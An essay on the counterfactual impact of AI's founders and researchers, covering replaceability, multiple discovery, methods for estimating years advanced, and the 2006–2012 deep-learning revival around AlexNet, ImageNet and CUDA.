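# Would AI have developed the same way without its founders and leading researchers?

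## What it means to ask whether a person changed the course of AI

The artificial intelligence behind products such as ChatGPT came out of fairly few university groups and companies, and the people who led them disagree about how much they mattered. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, spent decades developing the methods that today's systems are built on. He left Google in May 2023 and told The New York Times (2023) that a part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with the "normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Three years later Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made the opposite claim about his own role in founding it. "Without me, it would not exist," he testified, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

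Neither remark is much use as evidence. Hinton was, by his own account, looking for consolation, and Musk was asking a court for as much as $134 billion. Hinton's remark is also vague, because the "somebody else" might have done the work six months or fifteen years later, and with quite different aims. A commenter under *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, replied that Hinton is one of the few people who definitely cannot say this. To judge between them, we first have to specify what they disagree about.

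### Counterfactual impact, replaceability and years advanced

A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person. It can have the opposite sign from the visible result. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. The victim would have recovered fully under the paramedics' care, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the spinal injury.

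Replaceability is how soon and how fully someone else would have done what the person did. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it, so she has saved fewer than 100 lives.

Years advanced is how much later the world would have reached a milestone without the person. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses the example of oxygen, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered in 1772 and Joseph Priestley discovered independently in 1774. Scheele therefore advanced the discovery by about two years, regardless of how important oxygen turned out to be. The following sections call Priestley the independent runner-up, meaning the next to reach a result without having learned from the first.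 This condition is hard to meet in AI because the second lab to build something has usually read the first lab's paper or hired some of its staff, so the date of its result shows little about how long it would have needed alone.

Some discoveries are "singular", meaning that no one else was close to making them. *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, another forum post, points to Wikipedia's list of multiple discoveries (the same result, reached by two or more people independently) and says that nobody seems to have made a list of singular ones. Anyone who reasons from the existing list will therefore tend to conclude that individuals hardly matter.

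### Arriving sooner and arriving different

The "years advanced" measure captures only a speed effect, a change in when a technology arrives. A person can also have a character effect by changing what the technology is like, who controls it, or the rules its makers follow in building it. Someone who moved a technology from a military laboratory to a public university without changing when it arrived would have only a character effect. EA Forum's *Speeding up development* summarises 2013 work in which Nick Beckstead drew a similar distinction between speeding up development and "trajectory changes".

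High replaceability turns what looks like a transformation into a mere change of date. The philosopher Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, gives the example of farming, which people took up independently in at least five parts of the world. Whoever started it first only brought it forward. Ord calls such a shift an advancement and works out what it is worth. Let $v(t)$ be how well humanity is doing at time $t$, with $v_0$ the level now and $v_\tau$ the level at the end of human history, and move the whole curve earlier by a small amount of time $\delta t$. There are two cases:

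- Something outside human control, such as an asteroid, fixes the end date. The shift then swaps a stretch of time at today's level for an equal stretch at the final level, and is worth about $(v_\tau - v_0)\,\delta t$.
- Humanity ends through its own doing, say by inventing some fatal technology. The end then moves forward along with everything else, and the shift is worth about $-v_0\,\delta t$, which is a loss as long as life at present is worth having.

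So knowing that a person advanced AI by three years would not tell anyone whether to thank them.

Ord's calculation assumes that all of civilisation moves forward together, but nobody in this history had that effect. A researcher who brings AI forward by two years, and leaves law and safety research where they were, changes the order in which things arrive. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* argues that this is a separate kind of intervention, which could change the shape of the future a great deal. Hinton's later second thoughts concern this order. In December 2024, CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reported him saying that he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) was coming faster than he had expected and he wished he had thought about safety earlier.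 A large effect on the speed of one technology is therefore also partly an effect on the character of the future, and the two are separated only for convenience.

### What they were building, and who did what

The technology is the neural network, a program that roughly imitates the brain. It consists of many simple units, each of which takes a weighted average of its inputs and passes on a number. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training means running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time to make the right answer more likely. Backpropagation, the standard way of finding which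 direction to adjust them, starts at the last layer of units and works backwards.

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train a network, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Bigger networks and more examples need more compute. The companies that train the largest networks are called labs, and several of them say they are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

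A person can contribute to this by having an idea, by believing in it enough to spend years or money on it when most colleagues would not, by gathering the people who carry it out, or by paying. Some of these roles are harder to fill than others, and Hinton's career shows why it helps to keep them separate. Others had found the basic idea of backpropagation before him, though the 1986 paper he wrote with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made it popular. The network that his group used to startle the field in 2012 differed little in design from those Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s. Hinton was therefore one of several people with these ideas, but far fewer shared his belief in neural networks, which were already out of favour when he began his career in the 1970s and went out of fashion again after a revival. Business Report (2024) quotes his student Ilya Sutskever recalling that their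 ideas were "highly unappreciated by most scientists". Hinton also gathered people. LeCun spent a year with him, and Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky built the 2012 network as his graduate students.

Acting on a belief could bring financial losses or criticism. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, put billions of dollars into making graphics chips usable for scientific work, a small market at the time. By the end of 2008, Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 per cent, though most share prices fell that year. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, set out to label millions of images when her field was content with a tiny fraction of that number, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

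Money seems the easiest of the four to replace, since one investor's dollars buy the same chips as another's. But the other investor would have had to believe in the work enough to pay for it at the time. The list also leaves out labour. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk claimed credit for OpenAI's idea, recruiting and initial funding. OpenAI's lawyer answered, as KEYT reported, that the other founders had put in the "sweat equity".

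### A chain of events, 2006 to 2023

| Year | Event | What it built on or answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | Nvidia announces CUDA, software that lets graphics chips do general calculation | Chips for computer games |
| 2009 | Li's group publishes ImageNet, 14 million labelled images | Web image search and cheap online labour |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London | Little in the rows above |
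| 2012 | AlexNet, the Toronto group's network, wins the ImageNet contest | CUDA, ImageNet and the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s |
| 2013–14 | Google buys Hinton's company, then DeepMind | AlexNet; DeepMind's early results |
| 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and others found OpenAI | Google's lead |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a very large language model | The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 |
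| 2021 | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | OpenAI |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | GPT-3 and its successors |
| 2023 | Musk founds xAI | His break with OpenAI |

Almost every row depends on another. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet would have failed without ImageNet and would have been impossible without CUDA. After AlexNet, Google paid $44 million for the company that Sutskever had set up with Krizhevsky and Hinton. Sutskever went to Google and later moved to OpenAI. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Google already owned DeepMind by then, so OpenAI was partly a response to DeepMind. Anthropic began with people who left OpenAI.

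These links make credit hard to add up. Suppose, to use an invented number, that losing any one of Huang, Li or Hinton would have delayed the 2012 result by three years. Adding these delays gives nine years, but they would have overlapped, so losing all three people might have set the field back little more than three years. Further along the chain, the error can be to count too little. Without DeepMind, perhaps OpenAI would never have started, nor Anthropic after it, in which case DeepMind's founders share responsibility for whatever the later labs did, good or bad. Or perhaps Musk and Altman would have found another reason to start OpenAI.

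### The two positions

One view is that the founders started a race and then sped it up. People who hold it can point to how few researchers worked on the approach that won, and how little encouragement they had. An older method won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, with such small gains that Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right. Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep neural network. After that, each success brought in a competitor. Google bought Hinton's team and DeepMind, worry about Google led to OpenAI, and quarrels at OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. Several of these founders said they were acting for the sake of safety, but each new lab still added to the demand for chips and researchers and gave its rivals another reason to hurry. On this view, the world might have had years more to prepare if a handful of people had chosen differently.

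The opposite view is that the founders were replaceable, because the timing of the breakthrough depended on chips and data. LeCun had nearly the right design in the 1990s, but a network he described in 1998 had 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had 60 million. Nobody in the early 1990s had the chips to train a network that large or the pictures to train it on. By 2012 both existed, thanks largely to computer games and the web, and somebody was going to put them together. A reader who commented under the Understanding AI article went further and defended the sceptics, arguing that the separate parts did not work and only the combination did. Amodei claimed a character effect without a speed effect in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025. He called the technology's progress "inexorable" but wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", meaning that people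 could change the way it happens.

The two sides could agree on nearly every fact in the table and still disagree about whether chips and data were background conditions or the work of particular people who might have done something else. CUDA supports the second view, since Huang kept funding it despite his investors' doubts. ImageNet supports both views. Li persisted when others would have stopped, but she and her student Jia Deng had calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years, and other groups could also have used it once it opened.

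### Founding, funding, joining and leaving

Anyone deciding whether to start an AI lab assumes one of these positions, knowingly or not. A founder who means to run a safer lab hopes to change the character of AI but risks speeding up its arrival. If AI would arrive at about the same date regardless, that risk is small and the case for entering is fairly good. If founders do affect the date, another competitor may do harm that its good conduct cannot make up for. 80,000 Hours adds a less obvious danger, that a new project can prevent someone else from setting up a better version of it.

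According to the EA Forum's entry on replaceability, a funder has to ask whether another donor would have filled the gap. A grant that only replaces another donor's money doesn't make anything happen sooner. It may still buy a seat on the board, and with it some influence over the lab's character.

If someone else would otherwise take a job at an AI lab, the person who takes it has less impact than it appears, but that doesn't show how much less. 80,000 Hours raised this objection to the argument "if I don't, someone else will", which is Hinton's excuse applied to a future choice. It had previously presented a version of that argument itself, at times as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, and in 2015 it apologised for having made the matter look too simple. Half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm. The employer might also have found nobody else at that salary, and the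 person it hired was presumably the best candidate and may be much better than the next. The candidate who lost out works somewhere else, with effects of their own. And on most moral theories that look beyond consequences, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him.

The same question applies to leaving a lab. A researcher who is easily replaced hardly slows the lab by resigning, and gives up whatever influence they had over how it behaves. But resigning can also free people to do things they couldn't do inside. According to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Amodei and Olah left OpenAI and started a competitor.

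## How to estimate the years one person advanced a technology

The number of years a person advanced a technology is the difference between when it appeared and when it would have appeared without them. To estimate the second date, researchers have looked at who reached the result next, how far it exceeded the earlier trend, how much compute it saved, and what happened to a field after one of its leaders died. When they can't use these methods, they ask people who know the field. Estimates for the same person can differ a lot, partly because the methods don't all measure the same thing.

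### The gap to the independent runner-up

The simplest method is to count the time between the first result and the next independent one. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray got to the patent office, according to an article by Brian Potter quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). By this method, Bell advanced the telephone by less than a day.

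In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. In a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on a single inventor.

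Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that enough investigators must also be paying attention to the problem. He thought that discoveries with only one discoverer were the exception and needed a special explanation. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, discusses this view as "Merton's Hypothesis". According to Brooke, one of Merton's arguments was that scientists worry about priority because they expect to be beaten. A single discovery would then be one that others would also have made if somebody hadn't made it first. That may often be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can always explain the lack of a second discoverer by saying that a rival gave up.

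Some rivals give up when another team publishes first. *How common is independent discovery?*, by Clancy, points out that people capable of rediscovering something are also likely to hear that it has been done, and that patents and academic credit go mostly to whoever was first. If a rival is six months from a result when another team publishes it, she may drop the project without anyone recording how close she was, and the winning team then looks indispensable.

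If a rival reads the paper and reproduces the result six months later, using those six months as the estimate would understate how far the original researcher advanced the technology, because they measure only how long copying takes. In AI, a competitor can learn where to spend its money just from hearing that something worked.

The cleanest evidence therefore comes from results that failed to spread. In one of Merton's examples, recounted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. But scientific communities separated by war or politics have also come to study different topics. After the First World War broke out, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and Clancy describes research showing that the two sides' topics diverged further each year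 until the war ended. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively.

### Newton, Shannon and Mendel

Members of LessWrong have argued about how much a researcher mattered if someone else was close to the same discovery. The essay *Leading The Parade* describes some famous researchers as walking slightly ahead of a crowd that was going the same way. It gives Isaac Newton as an example, since Gottfried Leibniz also developed calculus, and Claude Shannon as a counterexample. Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of how much information a communication channel can carry. According to *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, the closest earlier work to his was 20 years older and had none of the core ideas.

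Readers objected to both examples. One doubted that more than about five people in Newton's time could have come up with calculus. If so, the existence of Leibniz shows only that more than one person could. Another suggested that Shannon was among the first hundred people to encounter his problem. If so, his lack of rivals would mean that few people had tried to solve it, and wouldn't show that it was exceptionally hard.

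Another difficulty is that the gap between a discoverer and the runner-up tends to be easiest to measure when the discoverer changed little. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists took little notice until several of them rediscovered the laws around 1900. That gap of about 34 years is unusually trustworthy because so few people had read him. But genetics began to grow quickly in 1900 more or less as it would have without him. A commenter on the forum observed that a single discovery is hard to verify unless people neglected it for a long time afterwards.

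Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, found a compatible result in American patents. They scored each patent on its novelty, its later impact and how far it made earlier work obsolete, and compared the scores with those of patents by members of the National Inventors Hall of Fame. A patent's weakest score determined how likely it was to count as paradigm-shifting, so a very novel patent with little later impact was unlikely to qualify.

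### How often someone else gets there

A list of multiple discoveries shows that they happen, but not how often. Lemley says in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011) disputes his account of several cases, including Thomas Edison, the Wright brothers and James Watt. Some such disputes depend on how broadly one describes the invention. For example, only a small share of the many people who made an electric light made one that a city could use.

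Clancy instead looked for studies that start from a whole population of ideas, famous or not:

| Population | Share with a simultaneous independent discovery |
| --- | --- |
| Projects of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, surveyed in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patents, from disputes decided in 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

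If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between $0.97^{20}$ and $0.98^{20}$, or 54 to 67 per cent. So most ordinary papers might have no replacement for decades.

Important ideas attract more people, though. In one dataset, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If ideas had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each year, only 12 per cent would remain undiscovered after 20 years. Clancy concludes that someone else would probably have found the central ideas in human knowledge, but might not have found the minor ones. The exception is an idea that proves very important but looked unpromising beforehand. Few people work on such an idea, and if one of them gives up, it may be a long time before someone else tries. Most of the field considered neural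 networks unpromising for long periods, which is one reason to be careful about calling their leading advocates replaceable.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, attempted a test on a much larger scale, with more than 40 million journal articles from 1900 to 2020. They used the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it drew on:

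$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and $N_k$ is the number that cite only the references. $D$ is 1 when all of these later papers cite the paper and none of its references.

Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. They grouped papers that displaced the same most-cited reference and treated each group as versions of one breakthrough. To check that displacement happens within a topic, they examined the top 2 per cent of all papers by score. Of these, 62 per cent were in the same field as their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5 per cent expected by chance.

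The group sizes had a long tail, meaning a few breakthroughs had very many versions. Merton's model had predicted a Poisson distribution, which is what you get when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. With an average of one discoverer per idea, for example, it predicts that 37 per cent of ideas have no discoverer, 37 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have two or more. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in three other datasets, including Merton's 264 cases. They rejected his mathematics but agreed with him that breakthroughs are inevitable.

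I don't think the data carry that conclusion, because displacing the same paper is not the same as working independently.

The caption of their main chart says that multiple discoveries "are not independent". One of their examples is the structure of DNA, where James Watson and Francis Crick, and separately Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, displaced an earlier model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. The grouping also shows only that others did similar work, not how much longer they would have taken to make the same discovery.

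The index can also score true twins too low. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that when one twin paper cites the other, that single citation can move the citing paper's score from 1 to −1. The ten landmark papers on which the index disagreed most with their own measure were all part of simultaneous breakthroughs. A cut-off at 0.2 can therefore exclude true twins while including pairs that learned from each other.

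### From the number of rivals to a waiting time

When the rivals stopped work, we can still estimate how long they would have taken. Suppose $n$ rivals work independently and each succeeds at a steady rate of $h$ a year. Together they succeed at a rate of $nh$, so the expected wait is about

$$\frac{1}{nh}$$

If each rival succeeds at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the expected wait is 2.5 years with four rivals and 10 years with one. Removing the same person therefore causes a delay four times as long in a field with one other serious contender as in a field with four.

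The actual wait could be much shorter or longer than the average. If one rival has a 10 per cent chance of success each year, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the result still hasn't arrived after 20 years. This variation also makes it hard to estimate the underlying rate from one observed gap. Priestley found oxygen two years after Scheele, so the wait in that case is known, but a single two-year gap is statistically compatible with an average wait of anywhere from about six months to nearly 80 years.

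The formula also assumes that we know the rivals' chances and that these are independent, so it can underestimate the wait when rivals might all reject an idea for the same reason. Suppose four rivals each have a 10 per cent chance a year or, if they share a prejudice against the right approach, only 1 per cent each, and we think the two cases equally likely. Using the average chance of 5.5 per cent, the formula gives a wait of 4.5 years. But the expected wait is 2.5 years in the first case and 25 in the second, which average to almost 14 years.

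$n$ can also vary. Whitty suggests that simultaneous discovery is less likely when a proof needs "big machinery", because few mathematicians can use it and those few coordinate their work. An AI experiment that needs a very large computer may have few rivals for a similar reason. A visible success can also attract rivals who would not have entered the field without it.

### Breaks in a trend

If there is no record of rivals, the result may still show how far ahead it was. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, fits a trend to earlier values of a performance measure and calculates how many more years the old rate of progress would have taken to reach the new result. If a measure had been rising by two points a year and an invention put it 20 points above the trend, the invention was ten years ahead. If the measure had been growing exponentially at rate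 $g$, a result $R$ times the predicted value was $\ln R / g$ years ahead.

AI Impacts applied this method to nearly forty trends and in 2020 reported ten events that each advanced a trend by more than a century at its earlier rate of progress. One was the *Great Eastern*, the steamship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed and launched in 1858. Another was the first nuclear weapons, which advanced explosive power per unit of weight by thousands of years at the earlier rate.

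Nobody thinks the world would otherwise have waited thousands of years for the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States, though with the help of stolen American designs. Shipbuilders exceeded the length of the *Great Eastern* in 1899, after 41 years. The main error in treating these jumps as years advanced is assuming that, without the inventor, progress would have continued along the old path at the old speed. Somebody else could have found the new path. The estimate also depends on the choice of measure, and a jump may reflect the work of thousands of people. The method can also underestimate an advance. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in AlexNet's error rate, even though the result changed the field.

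### The value of an idea in compute

Researchers can make this comparison more precisely in machine learning, because better methods and more computing power can partly substitute for each other. They can estimate how much more computing power the old method would need to match the new one. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computing power, and added a term for improvements in methods.

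"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. It also estimates that the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, improved performance as much as a 3-fold to 46-fold increase in compute would have. At one halving every eight months, that equals about one to four years of progress.

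The earlier estimate implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find where those gains came from. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Including other innovations from the literature still left the total below 100-fold.

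They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text in sequence, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as compute increased. By extrapolating this trend to large models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

So the transformer's value depends on the computers available. It was worth relatively little on those most researchers had in 2017 and far more on those of 2023, and any single figure for the years it saved leaves out this difference. The calculation also compares the transformer with the design it replaced, when it should use whatever people would have invented instead. And it values the design as a whole, so it doesn't show how much any one of the paper's eight authors contributed.

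### When an idea has to wait for computers

An idea can be ready before anyone can afford to use it. A milestone that needs both arrives at the later of two dates:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{idea}},\ T_{\text{compute}})$$

A delay in having an idea holds back a milestone only once the other obstacles are gone. Suppose, with invented dates, that someone has the idea in 2005 and the necessary compute becomes affordable in 2012. If the next person would have had the idea in 2010, the milestone would still have arrived in 2012, so having the idea five years earlier didn't bring it forward. If the next person would have had the idea in 2015, the first person advanced the milestone by three years.

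Camille Jordan published most of a theorem about groups of permutations in an 1870 book, and Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved the theorem in 1979. Jordan was a century early, but he hardly advanced mathematicians' use of the result. Whitty quotes Peter Cameron's suggestion that the theorem had been of little use until mathematicians had the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous later project.

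The maser, the forerunner of the laser, was instead held up by the lack of an idea. According to Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, its technological and scientific predecessors existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes saw how to combine them. Each year by which Townes advanced the idea therefore advanced the maser by a year.

We can combine this rule with the waiting time. If the idea is $s$ years ahead of affordable compute and the expected wait for a replacement is $m$ years, the expected gain is

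$$m\,e^{-s/m}$$

In the 2005 example, $s$ is 7. With four rivals, $m$ is 2.5 and the expected gain falls to about eight weeks. With a single rival, $m$ is 10 and the gain is still about five years. Having to wait for computers therefore eliminates nearly all of a person's contribution only when they have many rivals.

The two dates are partly linked. An idea that makes training ten times cheaper also brings forward the date when a milestone becomes affordable, by about six and a half years if affordable compute doubles every two years. What counts as affordable also depends on how much someone is willing to spend, which may be due to a founder.

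### What happens when a scientist dies

All of these estimates rely on reconstructing what would have happened without the person. Sudden deaths let researchers observe something closer to that. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, and his co-authors compared what happened after eminent life scientists died prematurely with what happened around similar scientists who lived. Deaths are useful for this comparison because, unlike resignations, they seldom result from research going badly.

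In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 scientists who died unexpectedly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The decline extended beyond the closest collaborators and was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

A later study by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), reached the opposite conclusion after examining the research areas of 452 stars who died early. Collaborators published less in those areas, but outsiders published roughly 8 per cent more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of these outsiders had not worked in the area before. It seems that a leading scientist's presence alone can discourage other approaches.

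A founder's absence may therefore affect other people's work too. The people around the founder may do worse while newcomers do better, and the field may change direction even if its total output stays the same. But these studies measure papers and citations, not the dates of breakthroughs. Most of the stars had already trained students and published their main ideas, so their deaths show the effect of losing them from that point on, not what the field would have looked like if they had never entered it. Findings about life scientists with laboratories and government grants may also apply poorly to the heads of AI companies.

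### Expert judgement

Most estimates of how many years a founder advanced AI rest on one person's opinion, usually a remark in a biography. A careful researcher would ask several knowledgeable people separately, have each name who would probably have done the work instead, and collect a range of dates rather than a single guess.

Albert Einstein and his biographer Walter Isaacson disagreed about how soon someone else would have discovered special relativity. Einstein said that it was ripe for discovery in 1905, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. Isaacson thought that someone else would have found it, but not for at least ten years. Lorentz and Poincaré did not accept the full theory even after reading Einstein's version.

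Estimates for general relativity vary more widely, from days to about sixty years. One participant in an online discussion had heard a physicist say that, without Einstein, the theory would have waited until the 1970s. Another replied that David Hilbert had finished within days of Einstein. The first answered that Hilbert doesn't count as an independent runner-up, because he was completing a theory whose starting ideas Einstein had published years earlier, but admitted that the 1970s date was mainly hearsay. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each person counts as the discovery.

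The main weakness of expert judgement is that nobody ever finds out who was right, so experts can't learn from their mistakes. Hindsight also makes a successful idea look obvious, and founders have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part. People's fears at the time are better evidence, because they came before anyone knew the outcome. The physicists who invented the transistor at Bell Labs worried that semiconductor researchers elsewhere, such as those at Purdue University, would invent it first. Their worry doesn't prove that these rivals were close.

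### Two founders, and who gets the credit

This section has so far considered removing one person and leaving everyone else in place. When several people found something together, what each one changed and how much credit each deserves are different questions. A founder's marginal impact is what would be lost if only that founder were missing. A Shapley share, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is the founder's average contribution over all the orders in which the founders could have joined.

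Suppose a lab founded by Ann and Ben brings a milestone forward by ten years, and either founder could have done it alone. Removing Ann loses nothing, because Ben is still there, and the same is true of removing Ben. Each has a marginal impact of zero, although together they gained ten years. The Shapley shares average what each founder adds over the two orders in which they could join. Whoever joins first adds ten years and the other adds none, so each founder's share is five years.

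Now suppose that both were needed. Removing either one loses all ten years, so each has a marginal impact of ten years, and the two impacts add up to twice what the lab achieved. Whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds ten years, so each person's share is again five years.

| | Marginal impact of each | Shapley share of each | Total gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either founder would have sufficed | 0 years | 5 years | 10 years |
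| Both founders were needed | 10 years | 5 years | 10 years |

Shapley shares always add up to the total, which makes them attractive for dividing credit or money. But they are identical in these two cases, even though the effect of one founder leaving differs greatly. They also depend on whom we include. If three people could each have done the job alone, each gets a third, and adding the chip maker or the first investor changes everyone's share.

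Someone deciding whether to join or leave a lab needs to know how much difference their presence would make. Dividing credit for what the lab has already produced is a different problem. In Musk's lawsuit, for example, an expert estimated his share of OpenAI's value. That estimate could be a reasonable division of credit without showing that OpenAI would not have existed without him.

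## The deep-learning revival, 2006 to 2012

In 2006 most computer scientists thought that neural networks had already been tried and had failed. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher and himself a sceptic, recalls in Communications of the ACM a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title made NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, less likely to accept it. By 2013, Hinton told VentureBeat, "pretty much all the computer vision research had switched to neural nets". The method they switched to is called deep learning because its networks have many layers of units between the input and the answer. How long the switch would have taken without Hinton, Li or Huang depends on who else was close to the same advances, and on how many of those people had learned the method from Hinton.

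### What AlexNet did in the contest

The ImageNet contest gave every team the same 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and tested their programs on new photographs. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the second-best team, from the University of Tokyo.

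Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton got the 15.3 per cent by averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on extra pictures, as they explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Five networks without the extra pictures reached 16.4 per cent, and a single network reached 18.2 per cent, which would still have won easily. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, use the 16.4 per cent figure in their history of the contest:

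| Year | Winner | Error rate | Deep network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | No |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | No |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | Yes |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Yes |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Yes |

By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.57 per cent, lower than a trained person's rate of about 5 per cent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

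It's hard to say whether AlexNet broke the trend, because the earlier trend consists of two data points. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011. Another fall of that size would have brought it to 23.4 per cent in 2012. AlexNet did 7 points better, which put it about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives this estimate, along with estimates of four years using the logarithm of the error and six using its reciprocal. AI Impacts prefers the last two because going from 50 to 49 per cent is easier than halving an error of 2 per cent. All three estimates fall short of the ten-year jump that AI Impacts was looking for.

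However, the older methods may have stopped improving by then. The Tokyo team's 26.2 per cent was slightly worse than the previous year's winning score, and the Xerox team's error rose from 25.8 to 27.1 per cent. If that trend had continued, the older methods would never have reached 16.4 per cent. Either way, this comparison is with the method that AlexNet replaced, but the people most likely to have taken the Toronto group's place were also building neural networks.

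### Layers, pictures and chips

AlexNet needed many layers, a very large set of labelled pictures, and chips that could train the network in a reasonable time.

The network had eight layers. The early ones picked out simple patterns, such as edges and patches of colour, and the later ones combined them. When Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton removed any of the middle layers, the network's first guess was wrong about 2 percentage points more often. To speed up training, they used a simple unit that passes on its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In one test, a network with these units learned six times faster than one with the usual kind.

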